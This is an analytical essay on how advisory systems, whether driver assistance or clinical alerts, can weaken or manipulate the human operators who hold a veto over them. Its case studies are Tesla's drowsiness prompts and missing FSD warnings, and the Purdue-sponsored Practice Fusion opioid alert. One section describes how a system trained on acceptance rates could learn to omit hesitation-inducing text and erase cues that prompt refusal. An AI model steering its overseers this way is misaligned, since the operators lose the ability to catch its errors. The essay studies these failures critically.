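# Advisory AI systems that manipulate the human operators who check them

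## The human check on an advisory system and what counts as manipulating it

Advisory systems are computer programs that inform, warn or recommend while a person keeps the final decision. Examples include hospital software that warns a doctor about a risky prescription and the cockpit display that shows a pilot where to point the aircraft's nose. The operator is the person who uses the system and whose job includes catching its errors. A veto is the operator's power to refuse, stop or override what the system proposes or does. Designers often treat this veto as the reason the system is safe, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight for high-risk uses. But the same system often supplies most of what the operator knows when deciding, and an operator has little reason to refuse advice that looks right on the available evidence.

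Electronic prescribing software is one example. Its alerts are a form of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians warnings, scores or suggestions about a particular patient. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for them. When an alert appeared, the student could drop the medicine or override the alert. Students could always consult a standard drug reference, and the researchers told them to check it because the alerts were occasionally wrong. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the unsafe one.

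In every condition, the students could refuse to prescribe the unsafe medicine, but their understanding of the patient's risk changed. The drug reference was independent information, meaning evidence that reaches the operator without passing through the advisory system. It would have exposed the mistake, but having access to it was not enough to ensure that the students caught it.

### Shared decisions and misplaced reliance

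In the broad sense, shared control is an arrangement in which a person and a machine both shape the same action or decision, as when a doctor and an alert system both shape a prescription. Engineers often use the term more narrowly. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, reserve it for people and robots acting together on a changing task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances, such as a driver and an intelligent car that both apply force to the steering wheel. Their definition excludes warning systems and decision aids, which help a person perceive the situation but do not act on it, and traded control, in which the person and machine take turns.

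The broad sense suits the study of vetoes better, but the narrow one shows what advisory systems lack. Abbink and colleagues want each party to perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent. A driver can feel the car pull on the wheel and can pull back. An operator feels nothing comparable when an advisory system omits an alert. The system influences the decision earlier, by changing how the operator understands the situation, so the resulting choice can feel entirely like the operator's own.

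Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An older definition quoted by Lyell and colleagues describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, where a person does nothing because no warning came, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong warning. Some people in earlier studies looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so laziness does not fully explain the bias.

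Overreliance is following advice when the person would have done better without it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a behavior rather than a feeling, and notes that trust makes it more likely but so can a wish to save time. One of the paper's examples is lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Those lawyers could have looked the cases up, but an operator who has nothing else to consult can overrely without showing any automation bias, and telling that operator to be more vigilant would not help much.

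Good results do not prove that the check works, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes appropriate reliance to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. People who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well without that ability. No one can tell whether they would use the veto properly until the system gives wrong advice.

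### Four conditions for an effective check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight is effective at reducing a system's risks if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make enough of a difference to the relevant part of the world. An overseer with a working stop button has it, but one whose button is broken or whose objections are ignored by everyone in the workplace does not. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge doesn't have to be complete.

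Self-control means the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow through. On this account, a worker who hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control, but someone whose mind wanders because watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is unbearably dull does not. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

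The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues can shorten their formula to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An advisory system that deprives operators of the knowledge they need therefore also removes part of the ground for blaming them, even though they still sign the decisions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue for matching people's responsibility to their ability and authority to control the system. In one of their scenarios, a car can normally complete a whole trip by itself, but the driver must stay alert and take over when prompted by a message and a loud sound. The driver has a steering wheel and, in principle, a view of the road, but the clearest signal to intervene comes from the system the driver is supervising.

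An advisory system can damage all four conditions, but epistemic access is the most vulnerable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants intervening. Monitoring gets worse when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. If the adviser is the main source of cues, its output largely determines whether the operator ever sees enough evidence to intervene.

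Damage to the other conditions tends to be less direct. An operator who has only a split second to override the system has almost no causal power. Long stretches of correct advice make it rational for the operator to attend to other tasks. Sterz and colleagues connect the "learned carelessness" that may follow with a loss of self-control or of fitting intentions. Intentions can also suffer when overriding is more trouble than accepting. For example, an operator who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a bad recommendation through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes operators' motivation as overlooked, since most research has focused on helping people understand the system.

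### Manipulation, persuasion and plain error

Manipulation is covert steering of a person's decision that serves the system's objective or its owner's and bypasses the person's own judgment. There is no consensus definition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the boundary between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues set out four dimensions on which accounts of manipulation differ. They call these axes, so a case can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, but they also work as four tests:

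- Incentive: would changing what the person believes or does help the system score better on its objective?
- Intent: does the system behave as if it were pursuing that change, or is the change a side effect?
- Covertness: is the person unaware of how the influence works?
- Harm: does the person, or someone else, end up worse off?

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a health assistant that nudges someone to stand up. If the assistant does this because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may well support that person's interests. If it gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement, the nudge may be manipulation. All four criteria can be applied to this second case. There is an incentive, and there is something like intent if the assistant gives nudges because they raise compliance. The nudge is covert if the person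 takes it for medical advice. Harm is doubtful because standing up might do the person good.

Many ethicists would not need to find any harm beyond the manipulation itself, because they hold that manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. When the operator has a veto, there is a more practical reason not to wait for further harm. If the system steers the operator's decision, the check has failed, even if the decision turns out well by luck.

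Intent and covertness are both open to dispute. A philosophy post from Cardiff University, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), illustrates the problem with intent using automated A/B testing, which shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and can install whichever brings in more sales. The chosen version may exploit visitors' weaknesses even though the designer only wanted a good page. A definition that requires a person to intend the manipulation would miss this case, so it makes sense to judge intent by how the system behaves.

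Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in decision-making. Critics reply that some clear cases are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, for instance, lists continual nagging as a manipulative tactic. The critics have a point about manipulation in general, but hidden influence is the more serious problem for a veto, because an operator who notices pressure can at least try to discount it.

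Honest persuasion and manipulation both aim to change a decision. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides its purpose or gets around scrutiny. An alert that names a dangerous drug interaction and links to the evidence may put strong pressure on a doctor, but the doctor can inspect the reason and reject it. Advice can be true without being honest in this sense, because a system could mention only the facts that favour its recommendation. Coercion differs from both persuasion and manipulation because it restricts the acceptable alternatives, as when software refuses to save a prescription. Plain error may mislead as badly as any manipulation but has no incentive behind it, as when an alert fails to appear because someone forgot to enter an interaction in the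 database.

### How an adviser can steer

Few of the available methods require a false statement. Six of them matter most for an operator with a veto.

- Leaving something out. Operators may take the absence of a warning as an all-clear, as the prescribing students seem to have done.
- Timing. A warning can be accurate and still arrive too late to use. Abbink and colleagues make the converse point about wheelchairs that respond to brain signals: the chair has to communicate a chosen manoeuvre early enough for its user to overrule it.
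- Framing. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to judge the risk high, and Sterz and colleagues explain that such an anchor draws attention to the information that fits it. Emotional wording can have a similar effect.
- Stated confidence. Users mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy, according to studies that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews. Confidence can work from the other side too, by making people doubt their own judgment so that they lean on the advice.
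- Choice of default. This covers what happens if the operator does nothing, and how much work a refusal takes. The students in the prescribing experiment had to give a reason to keep a flagged medicine. That is sensible when the alert is right, and a push in the wrong direction when it is not.
- The explanation given. Explanations are a common remedy for poor epistemic access, but an operator often cannot tell whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the advice. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If the plan is misleading, their check starts from the wrong place.

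### Where the steering comes from

Every warning is worded in some way and arrives at some time, so finding one of these six features in a system is little evidence of manipulation. The next step is to find out how the feature got there.

Sometimes the owner designed the manipulation: a person or company chose the wording, default or omission because it leads to decisions the owner wants. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that routine and legally permissible design choices can create conflicts of interest and hidden influence. Contracts and design documents are the natural places to look for evidence.

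An advisory system can also learn to steer its operator through optimisation. A learning system adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. Suppose the reward for a prescribing aid were the share of its suggestions that doctors accept. During training, the system would try variations and come to favour any that raise this share. Better suggestions would raise it, but so might deleting a sentence that makes doctors hesitate. The system could learn to delete the sentence without anyone at the company intending it. Automated A/B testing is a simple case of the same process. Models that learn from human writing may also pick up manipulative strategies from it.

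The third origin is a fault with no aim behind it, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. It meets neither the incentive test nor the intent test, so it is not manipulation in the strict sense, however badly it misleads. The missing alerts in the prescribing experiment simulated such a fault.

Faults are still informative, because the operator sees the same screen whatever the cause. If an accidental failure to warn can lead most students to let an unsafe prescription through, a deliberate silence at the same point should work about as well. It might work better, because faults occur regardless of the operator's state of mind, whereas an owner or a training process can select the moments and wordings that operators are least likely to question. Faults also tend to leave traces, such as two instruments that disagree, but training a system to get its advice accepted may remove those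 traces if they prompt people to refuse.

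## Driver assistance: prompts and missing warnings in Tesla cars

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla, obeys traffic signals and changes lanes while a driver watches. Tesla classes it as Level 2 on the driving automation scale from the standards body SAE International. At that level the system assists with speed and steering, but the driver stays fully responsible for driving, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

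The driver's job is to keep watching the road and to steer or brake whenever the software gets something wrong. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) notes that Tesla has said FSD needs "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. A camera in the cabin checks whether drivers are paying attention. MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* describes a series of alerts for inattentive drivers and a strike system that can lock out those who ignore the alerts.

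The driver has to catch the software's errors because little else in the car could. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, so there is no second type of sensor to check the cameras against. UN rules for driver assistance also assume that a driver supervises.

FSD moves the car, but it also gives the driver messages about when to switch it on, when to pay attention and when its cameras cannot see. Drivers can see the road for themselves, but they have much less independent information about the state of the software. For example, a driver may see well despite a low sun and not know that the same light has washed out a camera.

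### The drowsiness prompts

Tesla introduced Driver Drowsiness Warning in 2023. Morris (2023) reported that the cabin camera would look for yawns and rapid blinks, and that the car would combine those signs with the way the person was driving before it sounded an alert and showed a notice. The notice reads "Take a break", according to Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning* page in a European edition of the Model S owner's manual, where Tesla also suggests that the driver consider stopping to rest. On the same page, Tesla warns that drivers must stay alert and in control at all times.

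On September 11, 2025, a hacker who studies Tesla's software and posts as @greentheonly reported that version 2025.32.3 had new wording in its messages to drivers. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025) reproduces two of them. One reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", and the other tells a driver who has drifted in the lane to use FSD as a help in concentrating. They seem to appear when a person is driving manually and the camera or lane sensors detect drowsiness or drifting.

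The magazine WIRED then reported that owners had begun to notice the messages on their cars' screens that month, according to Landymore's summary in *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode*. There is less public evidence from inside cars than from the code. InsideEVs mentions a "purported" screenshot in which the lane-drift message comes with an instruction to pull down on the screen to activate FSD.

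The same detection triggers the manual's notice and the new prompt. Following the notice means parking, but following the prompt means staying on the road and handing most of the driving to software that needs an alert supervisor. The phrase "stay focused" is odd here, because FSD can hold a lane but can't wake the driver. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* is more conventional and asks distracted drivers to pay attention to the road.

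The European manual also says that the drowsiness warning works only while self-driving is off. If cars with the new prompt work the same way, a driver who accepts the suggestion also turns off the monitor that just detected the drowsiness, and the car then relies on FSD's own attention checks.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, objected. Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Tesla that promoting FSD to a drowsy driver was inconsistent with the company's manuals and with what it had told the agency. Topka also warned that doing so could lead drivers to rely too much on the system and to think the car didn't need continuous supervision. Topka asked Tesla to say by September 30 whether it still stood by the manuals and, if so, how it reconciled them with the new function.

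The argument for the prompt is that a driver nodding off on a motorway may carry on whatever message the screen shows, and software that keeps the car in its lane could prevent the crash that a few seconds of sleep would cause. The news site Drive Tesla Canada, which CleanTechnica quotes at length, acknowledged this argument but also pointed out that the prompt contradicts Tesla's insistence that drivers stay alert. Tesla has made a broader version of the argument. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, lists a Tesla post with the line "A computer can never get sleepy", which the company followed with safety statistics for FSD.

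Those statistics are in dispute. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading. Even sound averages would not show whether the prompt is safe, because they describe all FSD driving, while the prompt is for people who are falling asleep. At Level 2, those drivers must still supervise the system.

Critics object to the prompt because it takes steering away from drowsy drivers. Alexandra Mueller, who studies driver assistance at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told WIRED that removing more of a drowsy driver's physical engagement "seems extremely counterproductive". Charlie Klauer of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute similarly said that giving tired people less to do can backfire. Landymore links this to what aviation researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which pilots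 who are used to reliable automation become less alert and don't notice when it fails.

The two sides disagree partly about what drowsy drivers would do without the prompt. Suppose 100 of them accept it, and 30 would otherwise have pulled over while 70 would have kept driving without FSD. The prompt makes things worse for the 30, who are now on the road drowsy instead of parked. It helps the 70 only if a drowsy person supervising FSD crashes less often than a drowsy person steering. That may well be true on a quiet motorway and false where FSD needs frequent correction. Without figures for both groups, nobody can tell whether the prompt prevents more crashes than it causes.

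The messages came up in Congress a year later. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative from Illinois, wrote to the Transportation Secretary on September 9, 2026, after NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a release from his office, lists his questions, including whether NHTSA had assessed the videos as a sign of a systemic problem, how well it thinks the cabin camera works, and what findings would lead it to seek a recall. He asked for a written answer by September 30. Claims Journal reported that Tesla, the Transportation Department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

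Krishnamoorthi seems right to treat the two prompts differently. An alert driver who drifts once can supervise FSD well, so suggesting it to that person is unremarkable. Suggesting it to someone the car has just classed as drowsy is, in the letter's words, "a fundamentally different safety question".

The videos show people who appear to be asleep while Autopilot (Tesla's older and simpler system) or FSD drives. They don't show that any of these people had accepted a drowsiness prompt, so they are limited evidence about the prompt. NBC News also reported that some drivers evade the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or covering it. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that a company that responds to drowsiness with "stay focused with FSD" has built its monitoring to keep the feature on rather than to keep the driver awake. That is a fair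 reading of the message, but it is an inference about motive.

On the four tests of manipulation, the prompt is a designed nudge, meaning a way of presenting a choice that makes one option easier while leaving the others open. People at Tesla wrote the words and tied them to a particular detection, so neither a learned strategy nor a malfunction is needed to explain the prompt. Tesla has an incentive to encourage the use of FSD, because it sells the system for $99 a month and people are more likely to keep a subscription they use. The prompt also passes the intent test, because its purpose is to get FSD switched on. Establishing whether Tesla wanted this for safety, sales or both would require its internal documents.

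The manipulation charge is weakest on covertness, because the message names the product, the driver can ignore it, and Tesla's interest in people using FSD is obvious. But drivers can't see the advice that the wording leaves out, and the reported text doesn't mention rest. Harm is also unproven, as Krishnamoorthi's release cites no crash that followed from the prompt. The prompt therefore falls short of a clear case of manipulation. It still weakens the human check, though in a less usual way than hiding information. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, it puts self-control at risk, because it encourages drivers to supervise FSD when they are least able to do so.

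### Warnings that came too late or not at all

NHTSA's investigation into FSD in poor visibility concerns the reverse problem, in which drivers needed a warning and did not get one. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million vehicles on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem as a failure of the system's controls "to react appropriately" when visibility drops.

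On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation and replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), redefines the alleged defect as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver appropriately.

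The new wording moves the alleged defect from how the car drives to what it reports. That fits Level 2, which relies on the driver as a backstop. A car that cannot see through fog may be tolerable if the driver finds out in time to take over, but a driver who doesn't find out cannot serve as that backstop.

For a warning to be useful, glare, fog or dust first has to show up in the camera image. The software must then recognise that the image is too poor to rely on, decide whether to keep driving or hand over control, and alert the driver. The driver has to look up, work out what is wrong and act. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between each of the car's steps. Small delays add up, and a car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres every second.

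According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Landymore describes footage from one of the crashes that prompted the investigation, in which a Tesla hits an elderly pedestrian while sunlight washes out the camera's view.

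Such failures are hard to catch from inside the car because the system relies on cameras alone. The software has to assess the quality of the images from the images themselves, and glare that hides a pedestrian can also hide any sign that something is missing. A radar that detected an object where the cameras showed none would at least produce a disagreement between the sensors. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind it.

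Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Electrek reports this as Tesla conceding that the update would have prevented only three, which is a stronger claim than NHTSA's wording. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and updated versions.

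The count of nine crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. The crash rate among the 3.2 million vehicles is also hard to estimate without knowing how far people drove with FSD on. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help.

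In its July letter, NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers "may have been unaware" that the conditions had impaired FSD's ability to detect and respond to hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency is inferring this from crash reports and has not established what each driver believed.

A better alert would address the first gap. The second gap concerns the driver's role, and people form their idea of that role long before they drive into fog. NHTSA's letter lists fifteen public statements and demonstrations by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk writes that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla says FSD can drive in whiteouts. Transport Topics quotes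 an earlier NHTSA letter in which Gregory Magno, a division chief in the same office, told Tesla that its posts conflicted with its stated message that drivers must keep control.

By the strict definition, the missing warnings are a reporting fault, not manipulation. Nothing NHTSA has published suggests that Tesla built the detection system to miss glare so that drivers would leave FSD on. The incentive test is less favorable to Tesla, because a company that wants people to enjoy using FSD gains from interrupting them less. Topka's email mentions an August 2025 statement about an update with fewer "nags", the word many owners use for attention alerts. A motive to reduce interruptions does not show that anyone acted on it here.

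In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which made the alert easier to miss. This change was deliberate, so it is harder to describe as a fault. Tesla may have had a good reason for it, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often, and NHTSA asks separately about Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections of poor visibility. The change can't have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened earlier, and NHTSA has not said that it contributed to the others.

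NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and for any studies of how it affected drivers' ability to respond. If Tesla softened the alert because most of the alarms were false, the change was an ordinary design trade-off, perhaps a poor one. If the aim was to stop drivers from switching FSD off, it would be much closer to manipulation, because few people would notice that a chime had been removed.

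Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026), but the analysis may end without one. In September, Krishnamoorthi's office described the investigation as ongoing, and news coverage up to early December reports neither a recall nor a closure. A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations by cars using FSD.

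### A crash in which the driver overrode the system

Crash reports often record that driver assistance was on, but this alone doesn't establish that it caused the crash. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described federal filings that list one of the two systems as engaged. A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how much such an entry can leave out.

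On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street where traffic has to turn right. It hit a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon (2026) reported in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* that the driver told police the self-driving software (FSD) was on. The NTSB confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD, but data from the car showed that the driver had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The weather was clear and it was still light, so poor visibility doesn't explain the crash.

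The finding is preliminary and covers the accelerator, but it doesn't establish who or what was steering. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that the driver told police they had passed out, and the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Pedal data alone can't distinguish a deliberate press from the weight of an unconscious person's foot.

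The NTSB's account contains no evidence that a message from the car influenced the driver, so the crash meets none of the tests of manipulation. The driver was able to override the system and did so before the death. Designs that rely on a human veto are usually based on the assumption that the person is safer than the system, but on that street the person probably was not. The crash is also relevant to the argument for the drowsiness prompt, because the pedals still work while FSD is on, and a driver who switches it on and then falls asleep can override it by accident.

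## Clinical decision support: the Practice Fusion opioid alert

Only Tesla's internal documents could show why the company wrote its drowsiness prompt. Prosecutors obtained such documents in the case of Practice Fusion, a medical records company in San Francisco. The company admitted in January 2020 that it had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the maker's drugs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the case as the first criminal action against a vendor of electronic health records, the software in which doctors keep notes and write prescriptions.

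Most of the detail comes from two court documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) contains what Practice Fusion admitted and agreed not to contradict. The formal charge, the department's *Information* (2020), goes further in places, and those parts remain allegations. Practice Fusion also had to publish the documents behind its admissions, of which there are more than 400 according to the department's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution* (2020).

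### A free record system and its sponsors

According to *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, a commentary on the case, Practice Fusion gave doctors free software, and sometimes free computers, and earned money from advertising aimed at them. It also charged drug companies for building alerts into the software. Tens of thousands of doctors and other providers used it in millions of patient visits a month.

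Drug companies had seen the potential of sponsored alerts years earlier. Jacob Reider, a doctor, was Practice Fusion's chief medical information officer from about 2009 to 2011, according to Telecare Aware's *A Practice Fusion coda*. In Docnotes' *When Sponsored CDS Is a Crime* (2020), he recalls that a company selling a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, proposed sponsoring an alert about patients who might benefit from a statin but had not been offered one. The alert fitted the medical evidence, named no brand and was easy to ignore. Reider was still uneasy, because clinicians would not be able to tell a sponsored alert from any other.

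His unease was justified even if the statin alert was accurate. A statin maker has a reason to pay for an alert about patients who should start the drug, but not for one about patients who should stop it. If sponsors decide which alerts exist, the advice as a whole leans towards prescribing, even when every alert is true.

The opioid alert went well beyond this. Prosecutors called its sponsor "Pharma Co. X", which the commentary identifies as Purdue Pharma. Purdue sold three brands of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive painkillers that release their drug slowly. The leading brand was labeled only for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not adequately control.

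When talks began in 2013, Purdue and Practice Fusion discussed using the record system to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion pitched an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at those on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and less profitable for Purdue.

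Practice Fusion's staff calculated that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times its costs. The director of national accounts told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and present it to the client in person. The proposal included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project.

The contract took effect on March 1, 2016, and Purdue paid $959,700 out of its marketing budget. In the contract, the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. Practice Fusion has since admitted that both companies understood the purpose was to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

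### How the alert worked on a doctor

The program went live on about July 6, 2016. A doctor who used it would meet up to three alerts and then a menu:

1. The first alert encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. The second appeared if the patient had at least two scores of four or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain. It suggested a Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about how severe the pain was and how it affected the patient's life.
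3. The third appeared if the patient had reported pain of four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. It told the doctor to create a follow-up plan.
4. To fill in the plan, the doctor chose from a drop-down menu in alphabetical order. Its entries included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

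Suppose a patient rates the pain from a sprained ankle at five in March and from a strained back at four in May. Neither injury is chronic, but the two scores would bring up the questionnaire and then the plan, which includes extended-release opioids as an option.

The rule-based software compared recorded scores with fixed thresholds and did not learn from doctors' responses. People chose the thresholds, the questionnaire and the menu, and Purdue's marketers took part in those choices. In January 2016, Purdue's director of e-marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the treatment later. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Purdue's head of marketing wanted to see a mock-up before signing off, and that Practice Fusion's salesman added extended-release opioids to the mock-up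 as a treatment option.

The alerts made pain more prominent in the visit and prompted doctors to plan treatment for it, but none told a doctor to prescribe an opioid. According to the charges, a Purdue physician noted in April 2016 that the questionnaire "can increase ERO [extended-release opioid] use". The same list of concerns included a warning that the program "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

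### Departures from the guidelines

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain on March 15, 2016, while the companies were still designing the alert. People at both companies, including Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, read it but did not build its recommendations into the alert. The contract cited a federal quality measure on pain assessment, which the alert followed only in part.

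| Accepted standard | The alert |
| --- | --- |
| Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release treatment (CDC) | Offered them from a score of four, including after separate bouts of acute pain |
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain (CDC) | Listed all treatments as equals |
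| Record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain (quality measure) | Asked for a plan only if pain was chronic or repeatedly above a threshold |

Purdue asked for the menu to list the treatments named in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, plus opioids. That article was about opioid abuse, listed extended-release drugs as a risk factor for overdose or addiction, and warned that it was not clinical instruction on chronic pain. It also recommended tools to identify patients with a substance-use disorder, but the alert included no such screening.

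The most important omission was the sponsor. In the civil case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* contends that Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts looked to providers like unbiased medical information. Practice Fusion had offered Purdue "unbranded" messages, which contained no product name to make a doctor suspicious. An internal email from April 2014 had warned that sponsored influence on clinical decisions raised legal issues that a marketing program with a banner did not. Doctors can discount a banner because they know somebody paid for it.

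### The effect on prescribing

By the end of November 2016 the alert had appeared in 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 providers. By the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, it had appeared about 230 million times. These figures don't measure how many prescriptions the alert changed.

Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the alerts increased prescribing, because patients in pain triggered them. A doctor with many such patients would see more alerts and probably write more opioid prescriptions anyway.

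Prosecutors also alleged that the alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* repeats this as fact, but Practice Fusion never admitted it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit the claim only if it broke the agreement and prosecutors took the company to court.

The companies presented a poster at a public symposium reporting that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The number of plans listing opioids could still have risen even though the share fell, because the alert also led doctors to record thousands more care plans a month. If 1,000 plans became 2,000, for example, those percentages would mean a rise from 331 plans with opioids to 404. The poster did not report actual prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and it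 left out the alert's marketing purpose.

The best estimate of the alert's effect comes from Li and Zhou (2025), *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They compared doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion in 2011, years before the alert, with doctors who had joined the same federal incentive program for electronic records but used other systems. Opioid prescribing in the two groups did not differ significantly before 2015. From 2016 to 2018, the Practice Fusion doctors had 5.9% more claims a year for long-acting opioids, relative to the comparison group. From 2019 to 2021, after the alert was removed, the difference was 11.6%.

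The average effect was larger after the alert was removed because the gap had widened gradually while the alert was running and then levelled off, so the average for the first period includes the early years when the gap was still small. Li and Zhou found that affected doctors were prescribing to more patients, not giving each patient more, and that the effect held among doctors who had moved or changed employer and so had new patients. Both findings make it less likely that the effect persisted because dependent patients kept asking for the drugs. Li and Zhou conclude that the alert changed doctors' habits, and in their model, this distortion of judgment accounts for about 54% of the effect.

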